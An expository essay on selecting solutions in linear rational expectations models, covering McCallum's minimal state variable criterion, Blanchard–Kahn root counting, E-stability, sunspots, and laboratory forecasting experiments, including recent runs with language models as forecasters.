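The best justification for discarding explosive paths is the transversality condition, which any optimal plan over an infinite horizon has to satisfy. Under this condition, the discounted value of remaining wealth must shrink to zero as the horizon extends. If an explosive path would violate the condition for the people who have to hold the asset, they will not follow it, so discarding it follows from the model.

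It is too strong to claim in general, as Okano does, that transversality conditions make the Blanchard–Kahn rule the only one consistent with optimising behaviour in a determinate model. Sims points out that these conditions typically restrict a person's total wealth, relative to how much the person values extra consumption. With several assets, one can grow exponentially while another shrinks, as long as the total satisfies the condition. A program that only counts roots will still exclude the growing asset's root, and may report a unique solution where the economics allows many. The rule is also doubtful for inflation, because a path of explosive inflation need not violate any household's transversality condition.

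Applied work tends to assume a unique stable solution from the start. *Measuring Colombia's Informal Output* estimates its model by weighting many sets of parameter values by how well they fit the data, and any set that fails the Blanchard–Kahn conditions gets a weight of zero. This is convenient because each remaining set yields exactly one solution to compare with the data. But it also means that the estimates could never reveal an indeterminate economy, however strong the evidence for one. McCallum's charge that the stability criterion defeats itself is a broader version of this complaint.

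A model can pass the test and still have a unique non-explosive solution that makes no economic sense, even to someone who accepts all the usual arguments against speculative bubbles. Mussa found this in variants of Rudiger Dornbusch's model of exchange rates and the price level, in *Economically Sensible Solutions for Linear Rational Expectations Models*.

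## Computing the minimal state variable solution

Mussa's finding shows that counting explosive roots can single out the wrong solution. McCallum's criterion excludes any solution that uses more variables than people need to forecast, whether or not the solution is explosive. It can therefore select an explosive solution, or one solution out of many stable ones.

### The definition

In 1999 McCallum defined the minimal state variable (MSV) solution by three requirements:

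1. The solution is a linear function of its state variables.
2. The set of state variables is minimal. Nobody can delete a variable, or a group of them, and still have a solution for every parameter value that the model allows.
3. If several values of a coefficient satisfy the equations, the right one is the value that keeps the solution minimal in every special case, including cases where a parameter is zero.

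McCallum first described the procedure, including the rules about deleting variables and choosing coefficients, in a 1981 paper that a journal published in 1983. He added the linearity requirement later because of a counterexample.

### Undetermined coefficients

Economists usually find candidate solutions by the method of undetermined coefficients, which Robert Lucas brought into this literature in 1972. They guess the form of the solution, leaving its coefficients unknown, and work out what people would forecast if the guess were right. They then put that forecast into the model and find the coefficients for which the guess satisfies the model's equations.

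The figure of 1.82 in the share example comes from this method. Let d be the dividend's deviation from 5, half of which carries over on average into the next year, and guess that P = A + B·d. The expected price next year is then A + 0.5B·d. Substituting this into the pricing equation and multiplying by 1.05 gives

1.05A + 1.05B·d = 5 + A + (1 + 0.5B)·d

Both sides must be equal for every value of d, so the constants must match and so must the coefficients on d. The constants give A = 100, and the coefficients give B = 1/0.55, about 1.82.

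If the dividend is constant again and we guess that the price depends on last year's price, P(t) = A + C·P(t−1), the same steps give 1.05C = C², so C is either 0 or 1.05. When C is 0, A is 100 and the price is always 100. When C is 1.05, A is −5 and a price of 110 leads to one of 110.50, as in the steady bubble. The model still has a solution when C is 0, so last year's price is not in the minimal set. The rule about deleting variables is therefore enough to exclude the bubble here.

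### A past variable that belongs in the model

That rule is not enough when a past value enters the model's equations in its own right. McCallum illustrates the difficulty with a model of money and inflation:

m(t) − p(t) = γ + α·E[Δp(t+1)] + v(t)

Δm(t) = μ₀ + μ·Δp(t−1)

The variables m and p are the logarithms of the money stock and the price level. Δ means the change since the previous period, so Δp is inflation. The first equation describes how much money people want to hold in real terms, meaning what it can buy. The coefficient α is negative because inflation erodes the value of money. If α is −4, people cut their real holdings by about 4% when expected inflation rises by one percentage point. The term v shifts the demand for money, and its change each period, u, is unpredictable. The second equation is the central bank's rule, in which money growth responds to last period's inflation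 with coefficient μ.

Taking changes in the first equation and inserting the second gives

μ₀ + μ·Δp(t−1) = Δp(t) + α·E[Δp(t+1)] − α·E₋₁[Δp(t)] + u(t)

where E₋₁ marks what people expected one period earlier. The natural guess is

Δp(t) = π₀ + π·Δp(t−1) + π₂·u(t)

(π is just the name of a coefficient here). If the guess is right, people expect next period's inflation to be π₀ + π·Δp(t), and a period ago they expected this period's to be π₀ + π·Δp(t−1). Matching the coefficients on Δp(t−1) gives μ = π + απ² − απ, or

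απ² + (1−α)π − μ = 0

The other two coefficients follow once π is known, because π₀ = μ₀/(1+απ) and π₂ = −1/(1+απ). The whole ambiguity therefore lies in the quadratic, which normally has two roots. With α = −4 they are as follows:

| μ | Lower root | Upper root |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.175 | 1.425 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.052 | 1.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.110 | 1.140 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1.5625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

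Both solutions use the same variables at μ = 0.5, so counting variables cannot separate them there, but it can at μ = 0, where the central bank lets money grow at a constant rate and last period's inflation does not appear in the model. Past inflation can then affect inflation today only if people expect it to, so the minimal set excludes it and its coefficient must be 0, not 1.25. As μ falls from 0.5 to 0, the lower root falls from 0.110 through 0.052 to 0, while the upper root rises from 1.140 to 1.25. The MSV solution at μ = 0.5 is therefore the one with coefficient 0.110.

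In the MSV solution, an unexpected 1% rise in the demand for money lowers inflation by 1.78 points, and about a ninth of that effect remains a period later. In the other solution, the same rise increases inflation by 0.28 points, and the effect then grows by 14% a period.

The procedure requires μ = 0 to be an admissible value, as McCallum acknowledged in 1981. If someone insisted that central banks always respond to past inflation, μ = 0 would be inadmissible and the special case could not be used to choose between the roots. That assumption would be odd here, but in other models it may be less clear which parameters can be zero. The quadratic also has no real roots when μ is above 1.5625. McCallum concludes that in such cases the model has no solution, because its specification is in some sense inconsistent. At μ = 1.2 both roots are smaller than 1, so the MSV root is not the only stable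 one, and at μ = −10 the MSV root is below −1 and therefore unstable.

### How an arbitrary shock gets in

Suppose that μ = 0 and that people also pay attention to last period's shock to money demand, so that the guess gains a term π₃·u(t−1). Matching the coefficients on that shock gives

π₃·(1 + απ − α) = 0

On the MSV branch, π is 0 and the bracket equals 5, so π₃ must be 0. On the other branch, π is 1.25 and the bracket is 1 − 5 + 4 = 0, so a rule with any value of π₃, such as 0, 0.5 or 50, is self-consistent as long as π₂ equals 0.25 − π₃. The shock was real, but it has already had its direct effect, so it matters now only because people expect it to.

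A coin toss can enter in the same way. If prices jump by 1% when the coin lands heads, people hold 1% less real money, which they are willing to do only if they expect inflation to be 0.25 points higher next period. The extra inflation then grows by 25% a period.

If μ is 0.5, last period's shock on its own no longer fits on either branch, but arbitrary shocks can enter through a longer memory. McCallum (2009), in *Causality, Structure, and the Uniqueness of Rational Expectations Equilibria*, works this out for a simpler equation in which the past and the expected future both matter:

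y(t) = a·E[y(t+1)] + c·y(t−1)

Besides two solutions that use only y(t−1), it has infinitely many of the form

y(t) = (1/a)·y(t−1) − (c/a)·y(t−2) + s(t)

where s is any unpredictable noise, of any size. The model contains one lag and these solutions contain two, so y(t−2) is extraneous.

### Models with several variables

With several variables, the coefficient π becomes a matrix and the quadratic becomes a matrix equation. Each solution corresponds to a way of dividing the system's roots into two equal groups, one of which determines how the variables depend on their past. If every variable can enter with one lag, a model with two variables has four roots and six possible groupings, while a model with five variables has ten roots and 252 possible groupings.

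To find the MSV grouping, an economist multiplies all the coefficients on lagged variables by a weight and lowers the weight gradually from 1 to 0. This is the same as lowering μ to 0 in the money model. The roots that reach zero are the ones that belong to the MSV solution. McCallum (2004), in *On the Relationship Between Determinate and MSV Solutions in Linear RE Models*, gives a two-variable example:

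| Weight on lagged variables | Root A | Root B | Root C | Root D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.476 | 1.089 | −0.937 | −2.702 |
| 0.8 | 0.410 | 0.927 | −0.870 | −2.540 |
| 0.6 | 0.336 | 0.748 | −0.796 | −2.362 |
| 0.2 | 0.147 | 0.307 | −0.607 | −1.921 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.459 | −1.616 |

Roots A and B reach zero, so the MSV solution uses 0.476 and 1.089, even though root C, −0.937, is smaller in absolute value than 1.089. A program that only sorted the roots by absolute value would choose A and C and find the model's one stable solution, which in this case is not the MSV solution.

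McCallum had to construct this example, and he expects the two methods to agree in most models. With a single variable and one lag, they always agree if a unique stable solution exists. He accepts Harald Uhlig's complaint that the MSV procedure is hard to implement, and suggests that even its supporters can usually sort the roots by size and trace them only when they suspect the methods disagree.

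### Other variables, and other functions of the same variables

The definition sometimes allows more than one minimal set of variables. In the money model with μ = 0.5, this period's money growth equals μ₀ plus half of last period's inflation, so anyone who knows one can calculate the other. A forecaster could therefore replace lagged inflation, which has a coefficient of 0.110, with money growth, which would have a coefficient of about 0.219. McCallum replies that the solution is still unique because both rules always give the same forecast.

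Terminology causes more trouble in practice. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja, whose work on learning is the standard reference, use "MSV" for every solution with the minimal number of lags. In their sense, the money model has two MSV solutions at μ = 0.5, with coefficients of 0.110 and 1.140. McCallum uses the term only for the first, so a statement that a model has "multiple MSV solutions" may be correct without contradicting him.

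A more serious challenge came from bubbles that depend on nothing except fundamentals. Froot and Obstfeld (1989), in *Intrinsic Bubbles*, studied a share whose dividend D follows a random walk in logarithms, with a slight upward trend. Its price can satisfy

P = κD + cD^λ

The first term is the fundamental value, a fixed multiple of the dividend. The second is a bubble, and its coefficient c can be any number. The exponent λ makes the bubble grow on average at the rate of return investors require. Because λ is greater than 1, the curve bends upwards, so an increase in the dividend adds more to the bubble than an equally likely decrease takes away. If dividends trend upwards by 1.1% a year and vary by about 12%, and investors require a return of 9%, λ must be about 2.74.

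Froot and Obstfeld fitted this formula to American share prices from 1900 to 1988 and estimated κ at about 14 and c at about 0.26. With these estimates, a dividend of 5 gives a fundamental value of 70 and a bubble of 21, and a dividend of 8 gives 112 and 78. Prices thus overreact to dividends, as they seemed to do in the data. Froot and Obstfeld acknowledged that a bubble of this kind is indistinguishable from a fundamental price that reflects an expected change in how dividends behave, so the fit does not prove that the bubble was real.

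The formula poses a problem for McCallum's 1983 definition whether or not it describes the stock market. Its only state variable is the dividend, which any solution would need, so the bubble qualifies as an MSV solution for every value of c. Froot and Obstfeld noted that excluding it would require a further restriction, such as linearity. They added that if calendar time is a fundamental, an ordinary bubble that grows with time also qualifies.

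McCallum accepted the example but rejected the conclusion that the MSV solution is not unique. He explained that he had designed the procedure to give one answer, but had wrongly assumed that linear models have only linear solutions. He would have included linearity in the definition had he realised it was needed. Requiring linearity forces c to be 0 and also rules out the bubble that grows with time.

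This repairs the definition, but neither the repair nor the share's pricing equation gives people a reason to expect a straight line rather than a curve. The bubble does violate the transversality condition, but excluding it on that ground relies on how the price behaves in the distant future, and the MSV criterion was supposed to make that kind of argument unnecessary.

The definition also assumes a linear solution, which nonlinear models usually do not have. McCallum wrote in 1999 that one can identify MSV solutions in some nonlinear models but that nobody had developed a general analysis. His later papers on MSV solutions still deal only with linear models. In practice, economists apply the criterion to a linear approximation of the model, so the answer, like the Blanchard–Kahn count, holds only near the steady state.

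### Where the stability conditions fail

Backus (1985), in *Nonuniqueness in Rational Expectations Models*, argued that McCallum's technique is very similar in structure to the usual stability conditions, and that it fails to yield a unique bounded solution whenever they do. Both methods divide the same roots into two groups. The stability conditions sort them by size, while McCallum's technique sorts them by the values they approach as the coefficients on lagged variables go to zero.

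The objection is weaker when a model has many bounded solutions. In Taylor's model, for example, a family of price processes stays bounded when the parameter is −0.2. McCallum uses only the necessary state variables, a constant and the current shock, and gets a single solution in which the price level is a constant plus five times the shock. The stability rule cannot single out this solution because the rest of the family is stable too.

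Backus is right that the other solutions remain possible. McCallum's criterion identifies one solution, but people could still coordinate on another. Whether the criterion "fails" in such a model depends on whether an economist wants it to select a solution or to show that only one could occur.

### Small influences should have small effects

The argument for the lower root relies on the claim that an irrelevant past variable should have a coefficient of zero. McCallum (2009) reports that many economists reject this claim because they think people may base their expectations on anything they like. If so, a coefficient of 1.25 at μ = 0 is not an error, and following it to μ = 0.5 does not show that the lower root is the right one.

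McCallum (2012), in *A Continuity Refinement for Rational Expectations Solutions*, responded by looking at a different special case, in which expectations have no influence. In the equation y(t) = a·E[y(t+1)] + c·y(t−1), where a measures the influence of expectations, this happens when a is zero, and the only solution is then y(t) = c·y(t−1). McCallum requires the solution's coefficients to change continuously as a passes through zero, because a model in which expectations hardly matter should behave almost like one in which they do not matter at all.

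With c = 0.5, the two candidate coefficients on y(t−1) are:

| a | Smaller root | Larger root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 99.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | none |
| −0.01 | 0.498 | −100.5 |

When a parameter that barely matters changes slightly, the smaller root passes smoothly through 0.5, but the larger root jumps from about −100 to about 100. The sunspot solutions contain the coefficient 1/a, so they fail for the same reason. Only the MSV solution remains, and McCallum extends this result to linear models with any finite number of variables, lags and leads.

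One reader asked McCallum why the case near a = 0 matters when a realistic value might be 0.95. He answered that an economist should first decide which formula is right for the model in general, and only then insert the numbers for a particular economy. On this view, a formula that gives absurd results for some admissible values is wrong for all of them.

That answer is only partly persuasive. When a is 0.01, an arbitrary belief would have to grow a hundredfold every period to sustain itself, so it is easy to agree that nobody would hold it. But an arbitrary belief looks quite ordinary when a is 1.25 and c is 0, because it fades by a fifth each period. The continuity requirement excludes this second belief because it belongs to the same formula as the first. Someone who thinks that people might follow a sunspot when a is 1.25 has no obvious reason to change their mind because of how people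 would behave when a is 0.01.

The 2009 paper also defends the choice on causal grounds. It argues that the larger root solves a different model, in which the past drives y directly and expectations play no role. The distinction between direct influence and influence through expectations is useful, but the share bubble does not fit the paper's description well, because last year's price affects this year's price only when buyers use it to form their expectations.

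### Determinacy of the coefficients

Another argument for choosing the smaller root does not depend on special cases. Gauthier (2004), in *Determinacy in linear rational expectations models*, treats the solution's coefficient as what people have to agree on and checks whether other self-consistent coefficients lie close by.

In the money model, set the shocks and μ₀ to zero, keep μ = 0.5, and let inflation in each period be β(t) times what it was the period before. The coefficient β may now change over time. The model's equation then requires

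β(t+1) = 1.25 − 0.125/β(t)

A constant β must be 0.110 or 1.140, as before. If β starts at 0.12, slightly above 0.110, the next values are 0.21, 0.65, 1.06 and 1.13, and the sequence converges to 1.140. If β starts at 1.2, the next values are 1.146 and 1.141. Any sequence that starts near 1.140 stays near it, so there are infinitely many other self-consistent theories close to the constant 1.140. There are none close to 0.110, because every other sequence moves away from it.

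Gauthier calls a coefficient with no such neighbours locally determinate and suggests that it gives people a natural point to coordinate on. He proves that in linear models with one variable and any number of lags and leads, only one solution with the minimal number of lags has this property. It is the one that uses the smallest roots, provided its coefficients are real. Desgranges and Gauthier (2003) reached a similar conclusion in *Uniqueness of Bubble-Free Solution in Linear Rational Expectations Models* by checking which of these solutions can have sunspot fluctuations close to them.

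Unlike the Blanchard–Kahn conditions, Gauthier's test can select a solution when many paths are stable, because it applies only to the coefficient and not to the level of inflation. Gauthier assumes that people already agree on the steady state and only have to find the right coefficient. When their beliefs about the level can vary as well, a solution is locally determinate only if all the roots it leaves out are explosive, which is the usual stability condition. The agreement with McCallum may also be limited to models with one variable, since the smallest roots do not give the MSV solution in the two-variable example above.

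### A classification and a hypothesis

McCallum claims two scientific uses for his criterion. One is to classify solutions. An economist who wants to leave bubbles aside can use it to identify a single solution to study, and every other solution counts as containing a bubble. Evidence about real markets cannot refute this classification. If inflation in some country did follow the path with the coefficient of 1.140, the criterion would correctly label it a bubble. People can still dispute whether "fundamental" is a good name for the MSV solution. McCallum thinks it is, and he offers the refutable conjecture that the MSV solution matches the accepted fundamental solution in all the standard, uncontentious examples.

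The other use is as a hypothesis that real markets are generally free of bubbles. This could easily be false, and McCallum concedes that economic theory gives no general grounds for excluding bubbles. He defends the hypothesis as plausible by arguing that the number of alternatives depends on how an economist describes the solutions. The bubble-free solution is one of infinitely many if they are described by their starting values, so a market would reach it only by a remarkable coincidence, but it is one of only two if they are described by the coefficient π. McCallum says it is unclear which description is relevant to a real market.

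The count weakens the claim that a bubble-free outcome would be a coincidence. But it is poor evidence that bubbles are rare, because the two possible coefficients need not be equally likely. At μ = 0, the second coefficient, 1.25, also comes with a different solution for every value of π₃, and McCallum counts all of them as one.

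## Choosing when the two criteria disagree, and what learning adds

In the money model, the MSV criterion and the count of explosive roots disagree when μ, the central bank's response to past inflation, is sufficiently positive or negative. In the table, α is always −4.

| μ | Roots of the quadratic | Result of counting explosive roots | MSV coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.110 and 1.140 | One stable solution (0.110) | 0.110 |
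| 1.2 | 0.324 and 0.926 | Infinitely many stable solutions | 0.324 |
| 2 | Complex, with a size of 0.707 | Infinitely many stable solutions | None |
| −10 | −1.075 and 2.325 | No stable solution | −1.075, which explodes |

At μ = 1.2 the bank's response adds to inflation, but inflation still fades with either coefficient. With the MSV coefficient, a third of any disturbance is left after one period, compared with 93% with the other. At μ = −10 the bank overreacts. If inflation starts 1 point above normal, the MSV solution puts it 1.08 points below normal in the next period and 1.16 points above in the one after that. By period 20 it is 4.3 points above normal.

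### Assuming stability in order to study it

McCallum regards the explosive answer at μ = −10 as the useful one. Economists often build a model to find out whether a policy would be stable, which they cannot do if they have already assumed a stable outcome. A bank that overreacts is a plausible source of instability, so a model ought to be able to show it.

I think this objection is weaker at μ = −10 than it sounds. Counting roots there shows that no stable solution exists, which is a fairly clear warning about the policy. It leaves out only a description of what happens next. The objection is stronger when a stable solution exists but differs from the MSV solution, and in 2004 McCallum showed how to construct such cases.

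McCallum starts with two unrelated equations of the form y(t) = a·E[y(t+1)] + c·y(t−1), plus a shock. With a = −0.4 and c = 1.5, both roots are explosive (−3.555 and 1.055), so the first variable has no stable solution. With a = −1.5 and c = 0.2, both roots are stable (−0.828 and 0.161), so the second variable has infinitely many. Together the equations have two explosive roots for two jump variables, but the rank condition fails. McCallum then links them with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02. The roots hardly move, but the rank condition now holds and the model has exactly one stable solution. The MSV solution is a different one. It uses one root from each equation, 1.055 and 0.161, and explodes because the first is greater than one.

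Suppose that last period the first variable was 1 above normal and the second was at normal. In the stable solution, the second variable must then fall to about 455 below normal, because the link is so weak that only a huge movement can restrain the first variable. It is hard to see how a market would reach this path. Yet someone who read only the solver's output would conclude that the model was determinate and well behaved.

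In models with several variables, the MSV and stable solutions coincide if the coefficients on the past are small enough. They also coincide if the matrices of coefficients on the expected future (A) and on the past (C) give the same product in either order and a further regularity condition holds. The system then splits into separate one-variable equations, where the criteria agree whenever a unique stable solution exists. When the criteria differ, the MSV coefficients change smoothly with the model's parameters, whereas sorting roots by size can make the solution jump because a small change in a parameter can alter which roots are the smallest.

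The case for assuming stability anyway is mostly practical. According to McCallum, Olivier Blanchard and Stanley Fischer's textbook recommends assuming the stable path unless one is studying bubbles, even if nothing in the model excludes the other paths. Someone studying the effects of a tax needs one path to work with, and this convention usually supplies the fundamental one. It cannot select a path at μ = 1.2, where every candidate is stable. For such cases, Blanchard and Fischer adopt the working assumption that the conditions for many stable solutions do not arise in practice. McCallum replies that this assumption is known to be unjustified in various cases.

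### Choosing the steadiest solution

Taylor's 1977 paper proposed another rule, choosing the stable solution with the smallest variance. In the money model at μ = 1.2, this rule rejects the MSV solution, whose coefficient is 0.324, in favor of the one with coefficient 0.926. A 1% rise in the demand for money moves inflation by 3.38 points under the MSV solution but by only 0.37 points under the other. The long-run variance of inflation is about 12.8 times that of the shock under the MSV solution and 0.96 times under the other.

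McCallum points out two flaws in the rule as a prediction. The first is that it may give no single answer, because most models contain several variables and the solution with the steadiest inflation may not have the steadiest output. The second, more serious flaw is that nobody in the model has a reason to act on the rule. A shopkeeper who expects inflation to follow the coefficient of 0.324 cannot make it steadier by forecasting with 0.926. A government might want low variance, but that does not explain why people would come to expect the solution that has it.

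### Revising a forecasting rule

George Evans proposed a criterion that does concern how people form beliefs. A solution has expectational stability, or E-stability, if people who start with slightly wrong forecasting rules converge on it as they revise those rules based on what happens.

If everyone expects the share with a fundamental price of 100 to trade at 110 next year, its price today is (5 + 110)/1.05 = 109.52. If they then revise their forecast to 109.52, the price falls to 109.07, and another revision lowers it to 108.64. Each round removes about 5% of the remaining error, so the forecast converges to 100. In the equation with a = 1.25, by contrast, an expectation of 1 produces an outcome of 1.25, and an expectation of 1.25 produces 1.56, so people who start near the fundamental solution move away from it.

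In the money model, people revise a coefficient. Suppose they believe that next period's inflation will be φ times this period's, plus a constant. If they act on this belief, inflation will on average equal last period's inflation multiplied by

μ/(1 − α + αφ)

plus some new constant. With α = −4 the multiplier is μ/(5 − 4φ). At μ = 1.2, people who start with a φ of 0.5 find that 0.4 would have been right, so they adopt 0.4. Then they find that 0.353 would have been right, then 0.334, and so on towards 0.324. A start at 0.9 also ends there, by way of 0.857, 0.764 and 0.617. Near the MSV root the slope of this revision map is about 0.35, which means that each round leaves about a third of a small error. At the other root the slope is about 2.9, so small errors nearly triple.

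This does not settle the choice at μ = 1.2, because people also have to learn the constant. The constant's slope is −α/(1 − α + αφ), or 1.08 at the MSV root. If people know the right coefficient but have the constant wrong by 1 point, their error grows to 1.08 points after one revision and doubles after nine. So the MSV solution at μ = 1.2 is not E-stable as a whole, and neither is the solution with 0.926. At μ = 0.5 the constant's slope is 0.88, and both parts of the rule converge. McCallum says that in this model E-stability and the MSV criterion select the same solution as long as μ is below 1.

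The result also depends on how far people revise their rule at each step. In the original test they replace the old rule completely, while in the version economists now use they move only a small part of the way. The newer test is easier to pass, because a solution can pass even if complete revisions would overshoot it. It also matches a realistic kind of learning, in which people rerun a least-squares regression as new data arrive. At μ = −10 the slope is −0.46 at the MSV root and −2.2 at the other. Complete revisions therefore lead only to the MSV root, −1.075, but small ones lead to whichever root is nearer, so both roots pass the newer test. Both solutions are explosive, however, and for explosive solutions E-stability does not guarantee that a regression would converge.

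### "Well formulated" models

Robert Lucas complained in 1986 that the MSV criterion had no clear behavioural rationale. McCallum offered learning as the rationale in *The Unique Minimum State Variable RE Solution is E-Stable* (2003), which proves that the MSV solution is E-stable in every "well formulated" model within a very wide class of linear models. The regression learners estimate the right equation by a suitable method, using more and more data on an economy that never changes. McCallum argues that if they cannot find a solution even under these favourable conditions, it is unlikely to prevail in practice.

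The strength of the result depends on what "well formulated" excludes. In the model y(t) = a·E[y(t+1)] + c·y(t−1) plus a positive constant, the average of y is the constant divided by 1 − a − c. As a + c rises past 1, this average jumps from hugely positive to hugely negative. McCallum considers this absurd and requires a + c to be below 1, the side that includes a = c = 0. A second condition prevents the same kind of jump in the response to shocks.

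In the money model, average inflation is μ₀/(1 − μ). If μ₀ is 1, average inflation is 100 at μ = 0.99 and −100 at μ = 1.01, so by the same reasoning μ has to stay below 1. But the model has many stable solutions only when μ is above 1. The equation with a = 1.25 fails the test too. In both examples, then, the theorem does not apply in the cases where counting roots leaves more than one stable solution. It does apply to some other equations with many stable solutions. With a = −1.5 and c = 0.2, a + c is −1.3, so the equation counts as well formulated, and its MSV solution is E-stable even though infinitely many others are stable.

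Evans and Honkapohja had published a counterexample in which the MSV solution is not E-stable but another solution is. It is a model of output, money and prices in which people spend more when their money holdings are worth more. McCallum replies that the result requires this effect to be implausibly strong, and a central bank that creates more money after prices have been high. The example also violates a version of the rule about jumps, because an expectation that prices will be 1% higher directly raises them by more than 1%. I find the economic reply more convincing than the general rule. A model in which a small parameter change turns huge inflation into huge deflation may be a poor one, but it may also accurately describe the effects of a very bad policy.

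McCallum does not claim that the other solutions are unlearnable. In the two-variable example with the weak link, both the MSV solution and the unique stable solution satisfy the conditions for E-stability. Learning, which McCallum had suggested as a promising way to decide such cases, therefore rules out neither solution here.

### Sunspots that can be learned

The same gap allows sunspots back in. Woodford (1990), in *Learning to Believe in Sunspots*, studied an economy of overlapping generations who hold money, and found a learning rule that can lead it to a sunspot equilibrium. People need not start out believing that outcomes differ much between sunspot states, as long as they allow for that possibility when they estimate. Learning therefore need not protect an economy from arbitrary beliefs. This result does not contradict McCallum's theorem, which covers linear models and does not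 deal with sunspot solutions.

In linear models the answer turns on how people write their forecasting rule. Evans and McGough (2002), in *Stable Sunspot Solutions in Models with Predetermined Variables*, found that for some parameter values people can learn sunspot solutions by least squares if they use a "common factor" rule. For the equation with a = −1.5 and c = 0.2, such a rule is

y(t) = 0.161·y(t−1) + k·z(t), where z(t) = −0.828·z(t−1) + noise

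The first coefficient is the MSV root. The signal z is a sunspot whose persistence equals the other root, −0.828. If people give the signal a weight of k, its weight in the data is also k, whether k is 0, 1 or 50. The same solution can also be written with two lags of y and no persistent signal, which changes the form of the rule people estimate. Economists had thought some sunspot solutions were unstable under learning because they had considered only forms like this second one.

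Evans and McGough (2011), in *Representations and Sunspot Stability*, extended the point to Woodford's setting. If people can learn sunspots that switch among a finite number of states, they can learn all the model's sunspots, provided they use common factor rules. The requirement on z is still demanding. In the linear example, a signal with a persistence of −0.5 would not work, and it is not obvious where people would find one with a persistence of −0.828.

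### Announcements in the laboratory

Experiments can at least test whether groups ever follow a meaningless signal. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, gave the first direct evidence that they do. Buyers and sellers traded in a market with two equilibrium prices, one better for some traders and the other better for the rest, while the experimenters made random public announcements. In a call market, where traders submit sealed bids and offers that clear all at once, the announcements determined the price in every session. In a double auction, where traders see one another's bids and offers as they arrive, the announcements did so in fewer than half. The wording also mattered, because traders had to understand the announcement in the same way.

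In *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018) made the test harder by using equilibria that everyone ranks in the same order. Six subjects each ran a firm whose workers were more productive when the other firms employed more people. The model has steady states at employment levels of 6.25, 12.54 and 16, and a firm's profit is 3.125 at the lowest and 8 at the highest. In each of 50 periods, subjects saw either "Low employment is forecasted this period" or the same sentence with "High", and then forecast the other firms' average employment. The instructions said that the announcements were random and that the experimenter knew no better than the subjects did.

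Arifovic and colleagues ran twelve sessions with 72 subjects. In six sessions subjects earned their firm's profit, and in the other six they earned money for accurate forecasts.

| Payment | Sessions that followed the announcements | Other sessions | Employment decisions near 16 after "High" | Employment decisions near 6.25 after "Low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 4 of 6 | One drifted to 16, one to 6.25 | 76% | 89% |
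| Accuracy | 5 of 6 | One settled at 6.25 | 84% | 98% |

Whenever the announcement was "Low", the groups that followed the announcements and earned profits made less than they would have by staying at 16. No session settled at 12.54, the one steady state that is not E-stable. Subjects also found it harder to move up than down. Choosing high employment paid better only if at least five of the six subjects chose it, so two cautious subjects were enough to make low employment the better choice.

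The training favoured the announcements. In six practice periods the experimenters secretly fixed the other firms' employment to match them, so subjects had seen every announcement come true before the session began. An earlier experiment by Marimon and colleagues (1993) used similar training, and its price cycles tended to fade towards the end. *The Power of Sunspots*, by Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, used no training. Two players each picked a number from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer their choices were. When pairs saw a clear public signal, also a number, they coordinated on it. When players also received private signals, some acted on those instead and coordination weakened.

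However, players do not always follow the signal. Arifovic and colleagues cite an experiment by Beugnot and colleagues (2012) in which players had only two options and one equilibrium paid everyone more. The sunspot disrupted coordination on the better equilibrium, but the players never adopted the sunspot as a guide.

### Forecasting a price that depends on the forecasts

Other experiments have no announcements and test whether people find the fundamental solution on their own. In *Least Squares Learning?*, Bao, Dai and Duffy (2024) gave subjects the correct form of the forecasting rule for a price and let them adjust its parameters over 50 periods. The solution was E-stable, and 97.8% of subjects came close to it in their price predictions. This supports the theory, but the subjects did not have to do the hardest part, which is working out which variables to use.

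In a 2008 experiment, Cars Hommes and colleagues gave participants less help. Six people forecast the price of a share that paid an average dividend of 3 when the interest rate was 5%, which gives a fundamental value of 60. The price equation was the same as for the share worth 100, with the participants' average forecast as the expected price. Participants did not know the equation, but they knew the average dividend and the interest rate, so they could have calculated the fundamental value. They earned money only for accurate forecasts. Root counting, the MSV criterion and E-stability all select a price of 60.

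Five of the six groups nevertheless produced bubbles. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) calculate that the highest price averaged about 13 times the fundamental value across the six groups. Four of the five bubbles grew significantly faster than the theory's rational bubbles, which grow by 5% a period, as one would expect if people were extrapolating a trend. E-stability assumes that people revise their forecasts towards what has just happened, but people who extrapolate go beyond it. The pull towards 60 is also weak in this market, because each round of revision removes only a twentieth of the error.

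The direction of the feedback from forecasts to prices strongly affects how quickly prices settle. In a 2009 experiment by Heemeijer and colleagues, some groups forecast a price that rose with their average forecast, and others a price that fell with it. The fundamental value was 60 and the strength of the effect was 20/21 in both cases. Prices settled quickly when the feedback was negative, as in a farm market where farmers who expect high prices grow more. They settled more slowly when it was positive. The forecasting horizon may matter as well. Evans, Hommes and colleagues, in *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, show in theory that a longer horizon weakens the feedback and so reduces volatility, and their short-horizon laboratory markets were consistent with this.

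### Language models as the forecasters

Researchers have since repeated these experiments with language models in place of people. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) repeats the 2009 experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With enough memory of earlier rounds and enough randomness in their answers, the models reproduced the contrast between the two kinds of feedback, though they differed from one another less than people do. In *LLM Trading* (2025), language models both traded a share and forecast its price. Prices stayed near the fundamental value, and bubbles were muted.

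Saxena and colleagues ran the 2008 experiment with 15 models, using six copies of the same model in each market, and found much more variety. Three models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, settled at or very near 60. Four, including o3 and Qwen3-14B, produced a bubble every time, and a fifth did so in 40% of its runs. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. Bubbles came mainly from moderately capable models, which could extrapolate a curve but did not work out the fundamental value. Qwen3-14B produced no bubbles when its reasoning was switched off. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. The best models may also have succeeded partly from memory, because Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the pricing equation, which was not in its instructions.

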